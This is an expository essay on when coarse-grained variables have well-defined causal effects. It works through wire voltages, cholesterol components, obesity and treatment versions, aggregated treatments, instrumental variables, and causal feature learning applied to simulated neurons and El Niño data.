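# When Coarse-Grained Variables Have Well-Defined Causal Effects

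## Micro-states, macro-states and interventions

Most systems that scientists study have more than one useful description. A physicist can list the position and momentum of every molecule in a flask or simply give the temperature, and an engineer can report the voltage on a wire to the millivolt or say that the wire carries a 1. Coarse-graining replaces the detailed description with the shorter one, deliberately discarding information. Many detailed states count as the same coarse state, so an instruction to bring about the coarse state doesn't specify which detailed state to bring about. If those detailed states have different consequences, the coarse state has no single well-defined effect.

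A litre of gas holds about 10²² particles and a brain about 100 billion neurons (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*), so experimenters have to act on both in bulk and reason about averages. A researcher can set every internal number in an artificial neural network exactly, but wants to reason about the concepts those numbers encode. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) warn in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that a compressed description goes wrong whenever the information it drops matters downstream.

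A wire's voltage X can take any value from 0 to 1 volt. Engineers read 0.5 volt and above as the bit 1, and anything lower as the bit 0. The wire feeds a component whose output Y is also a bit. The instruction "set the bit to 1" doesn't specify the voltage, so it has one predictable result only if the component responds the same way to every voltage read as 1.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value in terms of its direct causes. Xia and Bareinboim define it as consisting of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables, whose values the model determines; one function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The exogenous variables act as noise. Their values determine all the others through the functions, so they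 are the model's only source of randomness.

Suppose the wire's upstream driver D is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability. The wire's voltage is X = 0.9 × D + U, where U is noise between 0 and 0.1 volt. The output is Y = g(X, W), where W is noise inside the component. An indicator lamp L is connected to the same driver and lights exactly when the driver is on, so L = D.

Someone who reads 0.95 volt on the wire can conclude that the driver is on and the lamp is lit, so P(L = 1 | X = 0.95) = 1. Now suppose an experimenter uses a bench supply to hold the wire at 0.95 volt whatever the driver does. This is an intervention, written do(X = 0.95). In the model, it means replacing the equation for X with X = 0.95 and leaving every other equation unchanged. The lamp still follows the driver, so P(L = 1 | do(X = 0.95)) = 0.5. The output Y, however, responds to the intervention because its equation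 takes X as an input.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a noisier example with the same structure. A woman has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. When she has it, she eats a banana with probability .9 and gets a migraine with probability .9; when she does not, both probabilities are .1. On days when she happens to eat a banana, her migraine rate is .17/.26, or about .65. If she instead decides whether to eat one regardless of her potassium level, the rate is .2 × .9 + .8 × .1 = .26 either way.

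### Coarse-graining maps and realisations

The voltage is a microvariable, a variable of the detailed description, and the bit is a macrovariable. A coarse-graining map, written τ, connects them by assigning a macro-state to every micro-state. Here τ(x) = 1 if x is at least 0.5, and τ(x) = 0 otherwise.

Xia and Bareinboim build such maps in two stages. They first sort the microvariables into clusters, one for each macrovariable, and may leave some microvariables out. Then they divide the possible joint values of each cluster into groups, one for each macro-value. The wire needs only the second stage because its cluster has a single member. The temperature of a gas needs both because its cluster contains the motions of all the molecules, and an enormous number of combinations of these motions give the same temperature.

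A realisation of a macro-value is any micro-state that τ maps to it. Both 0.62 volt and 0.97 volt are realisations of the bit 1. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* treats realisation as a relation between values, in which many values of a lower-level variable correspond to one value of an upper-level variable. Fixing the voltage therefore fixes the bit, but not the other way round. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter, 2024) gives the usual definition, that there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower level.

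A wire at 0.8 volts carries a 1 by the definition of τ, so no further process is needed for the bit to change from 0 to 1 when the voltage rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The rise in voltage therefore doesn't *cause* the bit to change. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, call this relation between micro and macro constitutive and distinguish it from the causal relation between one system and the next.

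Woodward's test for telling the two apart is called independent fixability. Two variables can be cause and effect only if each can be set to any of its values while the other is set to any of its own, where "can" sets aside the causal laws. Voltage and bit fail the test because nobody can hold the wire at 0.8 volt and its bit at 0. Voltage and output pass because an experimenter can clamp the wire at 0.8 volt and separately force Y to either value. Woodward's own example is a nerve cell, whose ion channels are physically part of the cell membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley, who worked out how nerve impulses arise, used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the potential across the membrane at chosen levels, whatever the channels were doing, and then measured how the channels responded. The membrane's voltage can therefore cause the channels' behaviour even though the membrane contains the channels.

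The constitutive relation also bears on an old objection to macroscopic causes, which is that if the voltage already determines what the component does, the bit seems to have no effect of its own. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, traces the standard arguments of this kind to mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed when assessing a causal claim. On the wire, these arguments would require changing the bit while keeping the voltage constant. No experiment could do this, so the lack of such a test is not evidence that the bit has no effects.

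### When setting the bit has one effect

To set the bit to 1, an experimenter has to put the wire at some particular voltage. Chalupka and colleagues likewise define an intervention on a macrovariable as setting the microvariable to *some* value that the map sends to the chosen macro-value. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) does this in software by collecting the micro-states that map to the chosen value and drawing one at random.

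The choice among them is harmless under one condition. Every permitted realisation of the macro-value must give the effect the same probability distribution. In symbols, for all permitted micro-states x and x′ with τ(x) = τ(x′),

P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′)).

When this holds, the macrovariable has a determinate effect on Y. Woodward calls such an effect "realization-independent" and does not count a variable as a cause without it. Suppose that the component outputs a 1 with probability .99 at every voltage from 0.5 up and with probability .01 at every voltage below. Then P(Y = 1 | do(bit = 1)) is .99 whichever voltage is used to set the bit to 1. If the component instead responds gradually, with probability .99 at 0.9 volt and .6 at 0.55 volt, P(Y = 1 | do(bit = 1)) has no definite value until we specify which voltage to use or how to choose one.

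Xia and Bareinboim use a stricter version, the abstract invariance condition, which requires two realisations of the same macro-state to lead to the same downstream macro-value for every setting of the noise. The condition above requires only equal probabilities. For example, a component whose internal noise is a coin flip might output a 1 on heads when the wire is at 0.6 volts, but on tails when it is at 0.9. Both voltages yield a 1 half the time, so they satisfy the condition above but not abstract invariance. For any given flip, changing the voltage changes the output, which matters when asking whether a particular output would have been different. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), an earlier paper by the same pair, states that two values can safely be grouped when they are interchangeable with respect to everything downstream.

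Real systems seldom meet either version perfectly. Woodward treats complete irrelevance of the micro-detail as a limiting case and accepts weaker conditions, for instance that almost all realisations produce the same effect, or that the macrovariable accounts for most of the variation in the effect. He concedes that setting the macrovariable then becomes somewhat ambiguous.

### The map, the actions and the effect

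Whether the condition holds can change with the map, the set of permitted micro-states or the effect, even if the hardware stays the same.

If the component switches at 0.6 volts, a map that divides the range at 0.5 volts puts 0.55 and 0.65 volts in the same group, even though they have different effects. Dividing the range at 0.6 volts fixes this.

Restricting the permitted interventions would also repair it. If the division stays at 0.5 volt but experimenters can set the wire only below 0.1 or above 0.9, all the remaining realisations of 1 act alike. Circuit designers rely on something similar when they keep voltages away from the threshold. Rubenstein and colleagues include the permitted interventions in the definition of a causal model. They give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs, where the experimenter cannot reach the switch and there are no curtains. The model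 then contains four possible actions: do nothing, remove one bulb, remove the other, or remove both. They also warn that their own examples of valid coarse models would fail if they allowed a larger set of interventions. A correct claim about a macrovariable can therefore become false when a finer instrument makes new interventions possible.

Whether a coarse-grained variable has a determinate effect depends just as much on which effect is being considered. Connect a resistor R between the wire and ground, and it gives off heat at the rate X²/R. One volt produces nearly three times as much heat as 0.6 volt, though both read as 1. The same bit can thus have a determinate effect on the next component's output but not on the resistor's temperature. Chalupka and colleagues show the same thing in a simulated experiment, in which 100 model neurons respond to images. A horizontal bar in the image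 produces a pulse of joint activity with probability .8, and a vertical bar produces a 30 Hz rhythm with probability .8. Adding a vertical bar has a determinate effect on the rhythm, but its "effect" on the pulse is either 0 or .8, depending on whether the image also contains a horizontal bar. Similarly, in Woodward's account, temperature is enough to explain a gas's pressure, but explaining its specific heat, the energy needed to warm it by a degree, requires quantum mechanics.

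So a claim that a macrovariable has a well-defined effect is incomplete unless it specifies what the effect is on and which set of actions it holds under. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that everyday causal talk often concerns macrovariables whose effects depend heavily on how someone brings the change about, and that for these it may be hard to find any valid condition of this sort, however weak. That seems right for many social and medical variables. The problem is less worrying for the wire, because an engineer can list the permitted voltages and test them.

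### Predicting well and supporting interventions

A coarse variable can be excellent for forecasting and still fail the condition. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, contrasts an insurer with an epidemiologist. Suppose that moderate wine drinkers have fewer heart attacks only because some social or economic factor leads people both to drink moderately and to live healthily. The insurer can still use wine consumption to set premiums, because it wants to predict who will fall ill and does not plan to change what anyone drinks. But an epidemiologist who pays people to drink wine will not prevent heart attacks by doing so.

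Macro-states can also be defined by prediction alone. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, a good set of macroscopic quantities is one whose present values predict its future values as well as anything could, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. This criterion and the causal one can group the same micro-states differently. Suppose that the driver and the lamp share a battery, and that as the battery runs down, the wire's high voltage falls from 1.0 to 0.9 while the lamp dims. The difference between 0.9 and 1.0 volt now helps to predict the lamp's brightness, so a grouping made for prediction should separate the two voltages. They still belong together in a grouping made by effects, because clamping the wire at 0.9 rather than 1.0 volt doesn't change the lamp's brightness. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), an earlier paper by Chalupka's group, uses the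 term "spurious correlate" for a variable that records such purely predictive differences among states with the same effect.

The opposite error is easier to miss. In the model above, the driver only puts the wire below 0.1 volt or above 0.9, so observing it doesn't show what the component does at 0.55 volt. An observer could log a million readings, find that the bit predicts the component's output as well as the exact voltage does, and wrongly conclude that the bit is all that matters. An experimenter who clamps the wire at 0.55 volt sets the bit to 1, as the map defines it, but may get an output that the observer had no reason to expect.

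## Ambiguous manipulations: one value, several effects

In medicine and the social sciences, researchers often haven't measured the detail beneath a variable or don't know it exists, whereas an engineer can always measure the voltage behind a wire's bit. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude from observational data that high cholesterol causes heart disease and therefore recommend low-cholesterol diets. Unknown to them, total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying causal variables.

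### Total cholesterol

In Spirtes and Scheines's model, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low, independently of the other. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%. Total cholesterol is low when both are low, high when both are high, and medium when only one is high. HDL also causes an unrelated illness, Disease 1, and LDL causes another, Disease 2. The model has two versions of the risk of heart disease.

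| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | .48 | .4 | .1 | .2 |
| high | low | medium | .12 | .1 | .3 | .9 |
| low | high | medium | .32 | .8 | .3 | .2 |
| high | high | high | .08 | .3 | .8 | .9 |

In the first version, a doctor can set a patient's total cholesterol to medium with high HDL and low LDL, which gives a .1 risk of heart disease, or with low HDL and high LDL, which gives a .8 risk. The rate in the whole population is .484, so the same instruction can greatly lower or raise the patient's risk.

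Most people whose cholesterol is already medium have high LDL rather than high HDL, so observing them gives a third rate of heart disease, (.12 × .1 + .32 × .8)/.44, or about .61. A mixture of diets that puts half of its followers in each medium state gives a fourth rate, .45. The observer would conclude that medium cholesterol is worse than average, and the experimenter that it is slightly better. Their conclusions differ because they averaged over different mixtures of realisations. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and no hidden common cause of cholesterol and heart disease biases either result.

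Randomisation doesn't solve this problem. It makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, but the drug still determines which realisation the treated patients get. A large trial of a drug that produces medium cholesterol through HDL would give a risk close to .1, and so would a second trial of the same drug. As Spirtes and Scheines point out, nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the drug worked. The risk applies to that drug and shouldn't be attributed to medium cholesterol in general.

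Experimenters may not realise they are changing two things. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, notes that whether an action counts as manipulating a variable depends on which other variables the model contains. In a model with only total cholesterol and heart disease, a cholesterol drug appears to manipulate just total cholesterol, but it counts as manipulating HDL and LDL once they are added to the model.

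Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to report the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. One can give the whole range, here .1 or .8, or put a prior probability on each realisation and average, which gives .45 if the two are equally likely. One can also answer "can't tell". The last option, which they call misleading, is to give a single figure, such as .1, without indicating that others are possible. The range seems best whenever somebody knows the realisations, because it shows how much the effect depends on which one is produced. An average is useful only to someone whose intervention will produce the realisations in roughly the assumed proportions. When nobody knows the realisations, nobody can give a range, and "can't tell" is the honest answer.

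### Determinate effects and faithfulness

In the second version, the risk of heart disease is .3 in both medium states, so setting total cholesterol to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease however the doctor does it. Its effect on Disease 1 is still indeterminate, because the risk is .9 if the doctor raises HDL and .2 if the doctor raises LDL.

This well-behaved case conflicts with the causal faithfulness assumption, one of two assumptions that algorithms usually rely on to infer causes from observational data. The other is the causal Markov assumption, which holds that, if the model leaves out no common causes, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect once we know its direct causes. Faithfulness adds that the data contain no independencies except those the Markov assumption implies. This rules out coincidences such as two effects that cancel exactly. The usual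 defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences need exact parameter values, which have probability zero if the parameters follow any ordinary continuous distribution.

A determinate effect is one of these coincidences. HDL and LDL both have arrows into heart disease, and the arrows don't imply that heart disease is independent of them given the total. The independence holds only because .3 appears twice in the table, and it would fail if one of the two were .301. Faithfulness, strictly applied, therefore entails that the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is *not* determinate, and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax the assumption to allow such cases. The probability-zero argument looks weak here anyway, at least for artefacts, because engineers deliberately choose the parameters of a circuit so that every voltage they allow for a 1 has the same effect.

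Suppose that a search algorithm has data only on total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2. Diseases 1 and 2 are independent of each other, but both are correlated with total cholesterol. If cholesterol caused them both, they would also be correlated with each other. The standard conclusion is that cholesterol causes neither, so changing it would not affect Disease 1. But a drug that raises HDL increases the risk of Disease 1 from .2 to .9. The inference fails because "setting total cholesterol" means setting HDL or LDL, which cause the diseases. An algorithm that allows for ambiguous manipulations must return "can't tell".

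In the first version, the algorithm can answer six of the twelve questions of the form "what does changing this do to that?" if it assumes that manipulations are unambiguous, but only two if it doesn't. In the second version, dropping the assumption reduces the number from eight to six. The useful answer among those six is that the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease equals the rate of heart disease observed at each cholesterol level. The algorithm can infer this because Diseases 1 and 2 provide no further information about heart disease once total cholesterol is known, a pattern missing from the first version. So observational data can sometimes show that an effect is determinate even when the microvariables haven't been measured.

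If Diseases 1 and 2 are correlated because of a third measured variable, Spirtes and Scheines found no simple, reliable and informative way to reinterpret the standard algorithm's output. The data contained a warning sign in every such example they examined, but they had no general condition for recognising one.

### Obesity and the versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists have argued over the same problem with regard to body mass index (BMI), weight divided by the square of height. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) object that observational studies of obesity and mortality don't specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing. Different ways of changing BMI may lead to different mortality, even if they bring the same person to the same BMI. As *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) describes this view, nobody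 can say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year. One can say only how many deaths a particular intervention, such as exercise or diet, would prevent, and liposuction might prevent none.

Statisticians usually assume that this ambiguity is absent. Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption" includes a clause that no treatment has multiple versions with different outcomes. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, work out what happens without that clause. In their example, any of three surgeons might perform an operation, and each patient has a separate potential outcome for each surgeon. They call the versions irrelevant if each patient would fare the same with all three surgeons. As with cholesterol, versions can be irrelevant to one outcome and matter for another.

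If the surgeons do differ, a randomised trial still estimates a well-defined effect, the average result of sending everyone for surgery, each to the surgeon they would have been given, compared with sending no one. That is what a patient who can't choose a surgeon wants to know. But the estimate holds only for the current way of allocating surgeons. VanderWeele and Hernan note that a treatment may do better than the control on average even though some rarely used version of the control would do better still if everybody received it. Observational studies must also adjust for anything that influences both who gets surgery and which surgeon they get, such as a patient's health plan, even if it affects survival in no other way.

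The mixture of versions may also change when people stop choosing for themselves. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which may lead to three months of exclusive breastfeeding or to a few weeks with supplements. Mothers who start on a programme's instructions may continue for a different length of time from those who chose to start, so their babies' weights at three months may differ too. Sometimes only one side of the comparison is ambiguous. In *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, donor livers of different quality are versions of a transplant, while going without a transplant has only one version.

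For some variables, any intervention is hard to imagine. VanderWeele and Hernan analyse data on 229 older adults in Chicago, splitting them at a score of 35 on a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier depressive symptoms and other covariates, the lonelier group later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms. If no confounding remains, that figure estimates the result of an experiment that assigns each person a loneliness score drawn at random from one group or the other. VanderWeele and Hernan acknowledge that nobody could realistically run such an experiment.

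Vandenbroucke and colleagues think the demand for well-defined interventions goes too far. "An hour of strenuous exercise" is as open to the objection as BMI, because running and boxing may affect mortality differently. Specifying running still leaves open whether to sprint, then whether to sprint 100 metres or 200, and so on without end. They also point out that different drugs lower blood pressure through quite different mechanisms but bring largely the same benefits.

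The blood-pressure example is the stronger argument because it shows that the regress stops when further detail no longer changes the outcome. Researchers can find that point by experiment.

 

*Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) defends such variables on different grounds. In Pearl's account, do(obesity = x) stands for a minimal, possibly imaginary intervention that sets obesity to x and disturbs nothing else. It doesn't refer to diet or exercise, and if dieting affects mortality by other routes, those are side effects of dieting. Pearl compares obesity to the pressure of a gas, which nobody can change without changing the gas's volume, temperature or amount, though we still speak of the effect of pressure on the size of a balloon. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) adds that knowing the effect of obesity can make a drug trial unnecessary. If obesity itself had no effect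 on life expectancy, a drug that worked only by reducing obesity would have none either.

Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, show that any real intervention that sets obesity to x and affects cancer only through obesity has the same effect on cancer as the imaginary intervention do(obesity = x). Diet and physical activity probably affect some cancers by other routes too, in which case the effect of obesity is only part of their effect.

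These arguments deal with side effects, but the problem with cholesterol remains even without them. A drug that acts only on HDL and LDL has no side effects in Pearl's sense, yet using it to set total cholesterol to medium still gives .1 or .8. Even an ideal intervention must produce one or the other, because no one can fix the total without fixing its parts. Pearl comes close to granting this by accepting that BMI is a coarse proxy and that a vector of many factors would describe obesity better. The do-operator then applies to that more detailed description. The comparison with pressure works because the balloon responds in the same way to practically every arrangement of molecules at a given pressure. The dispute is over whether the body responds in the same way to every realisation of a given BMI.

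### Adding up unlike treatments

Economists often use totals as treatments, such as years of schooling, which count kindergarten and engineering courses alike, or crime rates, which combine thefts with homicides. In *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) ask what the estimated effect of such a total means, even if the underlying treatments are assigned at random. In their main example, the treatment is the number of activities a child does out of homework, music lessons and sports. Researchers compare children who do two activities with children who do one, and interpret the difference as the effect of one more activity.

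Comparing homework alone with homework plus music isolates the effect of an extra activity. Caetano and colleagues call this comparison congruent. Comparing homework alone with music plus sports is incongruent, because the total rises by one while homework disappears. In one of their examples, 80% of the children with one activity do homework, and 80% of those with two do music and sports. The remaining children in each group are split evenly between the other possibilities. However the children in the two groups are paired, at least 60% of the pairs compare homework alone with music plus sports. If homework adds 10 points to a child's test score and music and sports add 1 point each, children with one activity gain 8.2 points on average and children with two gain 3.8. A second activity therefore appears to lower test scores by 4.4 points, even though every activity raises them.

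The problem grows quickly with the number of components. With three yes-or-no activities, 12 of the 15 possible comparisons between neighbouring totals are congruent, but with five activities only 80 of 210 are. Caetano and colleagues also point out that if the average amount of any component falls as the total rises, some incongruent comparison is unavoidable. In their data on children's time use and non-cognitive skills, incongruent comparisons make up at least 30–40% of the weight in some of the estimates. Estimates that exclude them are about twice as large.

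They propose testing whether a treatment is too aggregated by comparing the average outcomes of people with the same total but different components, correcting for the number of comparisons. If there is no selection into the components, any real difference shows that the total combines versions with different effects. The first cholesterol model would fail this test (.1 against .8), and the second would pass for heart disease but fail for Disease 1. However, the test requires data on the components and covers only the combinations that appear in the data. It also compares averages, so it can miss versions that help some people and harm others equally.

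### What an instrument measures

When researchers can't randomise a treatment, they often look for an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. One study used restaurant prices as an instrument for the effect of calorie intake on BMI. But calories come from many foods, and restaurant prices presumably change the intake of some more than others. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) works out what the resulting estimate means when all relationships are linear.

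Take a treatment that is the sum of two components. Let β₁ and β₂ be the effects of one unit of each component on the outcome, and δ₁ and δ₂ the amounts by which the instrument shifts them. The instrumental-variable estimate then converges on

(β₁δ₁ + β₂δ₂) / (δ₁ + δ₂).

This is an average of the two effects, weighted by how strongly the instrument moves each component. In one of the simulations by Tsao and colleagues, the effects are 1 and 2 and the instrument moves both components equally, which gives 1.5. A policy that raised the total by one unit would have an effect of 1 if it changed only the first component and 2 if it changed only the second. If it added two units of the first and removed one of the second, the total would still rise by one, but the effect would be zero. An instrument that moved the first component three times as much as the second would give 1.25, so two researchers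 using sound methods could disagree about the effect of the treatment.

Tsao and colleagues identify two main situations in which the estimate gives the effect of the policy. In the first, every component has the same effect per unit of the total. For schooling and wages, this would mean that extra time in kindergarten has the same effect on wages as an equal amount of extra time in high school. In the second, the policy changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. They regard this second situation as highly contrived, which seems right for most policies, although a government that only extended the scheme used as the instrument might come close.

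Data on the total are little help in checking either condition. Tsao and colleagues prove that, when the noise is normally distributed, a model with hidden components produces the same distribution as a model in which the treatment is a single variable and the instrument also affects the outcome directly. Existing corrections for such direct effects don't solve the problem, because the right correction depends on how the policy would change the components.

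## Causal feature learning: grouping states by their effects

Total cholesterol is a problematic variable because researchers defined it before they knew what its components did. Chalupka and colleagues reverse this order in their method, causal feature learning, which first estimates the effect of each micro-state and then groups the micro-states that have the same effect. A macrovariable built this way has a well-defined effect by construction, at least on the outcome used to build it.

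### The causal partition

The method needs a detailed input I, such as the pixels of an image, and a detailed output J, such as the activity of many neurons. Each has a finite number of states, though the number may be enormous. A hidden variable H may influence both. The micro-level manipulation man(I = i) sets the input to the exact state i without directly changing anything else. The output then has the distribution

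P(J | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(J | I = i, H = h) P(H = h).

Choosing the image doesn't change H, so each value of H keeps its ordinary probability. Holding the wire at 0.95 volt was a manipulation of this kind. Chalupka and colleagues write "man" for such manipulations to reserve "do" for macrovariables.

Two inputs i₁ and i₂ belong to the same cell of the causal partition if

P(j | man(I = i₁)) = P(j | man(I = i₂)) for every output j.

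The outputs have a causal partition too, in which two outputs share a cell if they are equally likely after every manipulation of the input. The macro-cause C is the cell containing the input, and the macro-effect E is the cell containing the output. The intervention do(C = c) means manipulating the input into any state in cell c. The choice of state doesn't matter, because all states in the cell lead to the same distribution over outputs.

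If a component switches sharply at 0.6 volts, the causal partition of its input has two cells, the voltages below 0.6 and the rest. For cholesterol and heart disease, the partition has four cells in the first version of the model, where all four risks differ, and three in the second, where the two medium states carry the same risk.

No coarser partition preserves all the causal information. Merging two cells would put inputs with different effects under one value, and setting that value would again be ambiguous. Splitting a cell would create two values with the same effect, so the extra detail wouldn't improve predictions. Chalupka and colleagues prove that C and E are enough to recover P(j | man(I = i)) for every input and output, and that any other partition is either finer or makes some manipulation ambiguous. The partition isn't always much simpler than the original data, because if every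 micro-state has a different effect, each one gets its own cell.

### Learning the partition from an experiment

Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on the 100 simulated neurons described earlier. Only half of these neurons respond to a horizontal bar with a pulse and to a vertical bar with a 30 Hz rhythm. The image doesn't affect the other half, which fire noisily half the time and in a rhythm of their own the other half of the time, as might happen if an experimenter had accidentally put some electrodes in a part of the brain not involved in vision. The simulation also shuffles the order of the neurons, so the data don't show which neurons respond to the image.

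The two mechanisms work independently, so their probabilities multiply when both bars are present:

| Image contains | No response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Pulse and rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| horizontal bar | .2 | .8 | 0 | 0 |
| vertical bar | .2 | 0 | .8 | 0 |
| both bars | .04 | .16 | .16 | .64 |

The learning algorithm receives only 10,000 images, 2,500 of each kind, each paired with one recorded response. The positions of the bars vary, and the pixels contain random noise.

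The algorithm first estimates how likely each recorded response would be after each image. To do this, Chalupka and colleagues compress the data with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns a short code for its input, and then smooth over neighbouring examples. The smoothing is needed because each image appears only once, so estimating its effect requires data from similar images.

The estimates form a table with one row per image and one column per response. The algorithm clusters the rows to group images with similar effects, and clusters the columns to group responses with similar causes. The number of true cells is unknown at this stage, so the algorithm is set to make too many clusters. It then counts how often each response cluster follows each image cluster, and merges clusters with nearly the same frequencies. These counts pool many examples, which evens out errors in the original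 estimates. Finally, the algorithm trains one classifier to assign new images to the merged clusters and another to do the same for new responses.

In the simulation, causal feature learning recovered four groups of images (neither bar, horizontal, vertical, both) and four groups of responses (neither, pulse, rhythm, both), with probabilities very close to those in the table. An ordinary clustering of the responses would have split each of the four groups in two, according to whether the irrelevant neurons were in rhythm. Their rhythm is conspicuous in the recordings, but it is equally likely after every image, so the method does not use it to separate responses.

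A further algorithm looks for simpler variables inside the partition. It tries every way of merging the response groups and finds which image groups then have the same effect. If it keeps only the distinction between pulse and no pulse, the four image groups reduce to two, those with a horizontal bar and those without. If it keeps only the rhythm, they reduce to those with a vertical bar and those without. Chalupka and colleagues call these subsidiary variables. They argue that almost all systems have none, so finding some strongly suggests that separate mechanisms are at work. The number of groupings to check grows quickly, from 15 for four response types to 115,975 for ten.

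The test was easy in one respect, because Chalupka and colleagues knew which features mattered and supplied equal numbers of each kind of image. An experimenter who doesn't know which features matter has to show as wide a range of images as possible, and might still leave out the one that drives the response.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Experiments on this scale are often too expensive. Observational data may be plentiful, but some of the distinctions in them come from confounding. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) gives an example with an image and a single neuron. A hidden coin flip determines whether there is, say, a tree nearby. The tree adds a vertical bar to the image and also makes the neuron more likely to fire by some route other than the image. A second coin flip determines whether the image contains a horizontal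 bar, which, unlike the vertical bar, affects the neuron.

| Image contains | Firing probability when observed | Firing probability when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| neither bar | 0 | 1/6 |
| vertical bar | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| horizontal bar | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

Adding a vertical bar to the image doesn't affect whether the tree is there. The tree is there half the time whichever image the experimenter shows, so an image without a horizontal bar gives the average of 0 and 1/3, and an image with one gives the average of 2/3 and 1. The causal partition therefore has two cells, while the observational partition, which groups images by the responses that *accompany* them, has four.

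This pattern is typical. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational partition, so each observational group almost always lies within a single causal cell. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* stated the theorem for a fixed observational partition. Chalupka gives a corrected statement, crediting Jiji Zhang with finding an error in an earlier version. The corrected theorem fixes the causal partition and the confounding partition, which groups images that are equally likely given each value of the hidden variable. Among probability distributions with those two partitions, the exceptions have measure zero because they require exact parameter values, like the coincidences that faithfulness rules out.

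Exceptions exist, though. Suppose that a hidden switch is on half the time. Image A makes a neuron fire with probability .2 when the switch is off and .6 when it is on. For image B, the probabilities are .4 and .8. An experimenter who sets the images will find firing rates of .4 for A and .6 for B. But if the switch is on in 75% of the cases where A occurs naturally and in 25% of the cases where B does, an observer will see a rate of .5 for both and wrongly group them. The observed rates match only if the two percentages differ by exactly 50 points. The general proof similarly shows that an exception has to satisfy a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the hidden variable, and that only a measure-zero set of probabilities can do so.

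This is less reassuring in practice, because near-exceptions do not have measure zero. For example, if the switch were on in 74% of the natural cases of A, the observed rates would be .496 and .5, and it would take more than 100,000 observations of each image to tell them apart.

The theorem also relies on a choice about which equalities count as coincidences. By the reasoning that supports faithfulness, two images should never have exactly the same effect either. Chalupka assumes that such equalities exist, on the grounds that nature contains macrovariables, and treats only the remaining ones as coincidences. That seems reasonable for neurons that respond to a bar wherever it appears, but the theorem can't show that any given system is like this.

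When the theorem does apply, it greatly reduces the number of images an experimenter has to test. The experimenter can find the observational groups first, test one image from each, and merge the groups whose images produce the same response. For the neuron, four images would be enough, each shown often enough to estimate a firing rate, whereas there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 × 10 pixels. The experiments are still necessary, because the observed firing rates don't reveal which groups to merge, and none of them equals the rate an experimenter would find.

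### Bars, digits, oceans and job training

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* tested this procedure in 2014 on simulated data from the single-neuron example. After learning the causal groups, a neural network had to move an image into the other group with the smallest possible change. Almost 40% of its first attempts failed to change the neuron's behaviour. The researchers then obtained the true response to each altered image, added it to the training data and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, only about 6% of attempts failed, and the network had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar without changing the vertical one. The early failures show that labelling ordinary images correctly isn't enough, because an altered image may look like nothing in the original data.

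A second experiment used handwritten digits and human judgements. In each round, 200 online annotators judged 10,000 altered images, with five annotators per image. The networks again improved with each round, but this time they had to make larger changes. Changing a few pixels may be enough to make a network classify a 9 as a 0, but whole strokes have to change before a person reads the digit differently.

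The first application to real measurements concerned El Niño, a recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific, and its cold counterpart, La Niña. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) used 13,140 pairs of weekly averaged maps from 1979 to 2014, with wind as the input and sea surface temperature as the output. Full probability distributions over such maps are hard to estimate, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the average temperature map for each wind map and grouped wind maps with similar predictions. They then grouped the temperature maps by how closely each resembled those that occurred with each wind group.

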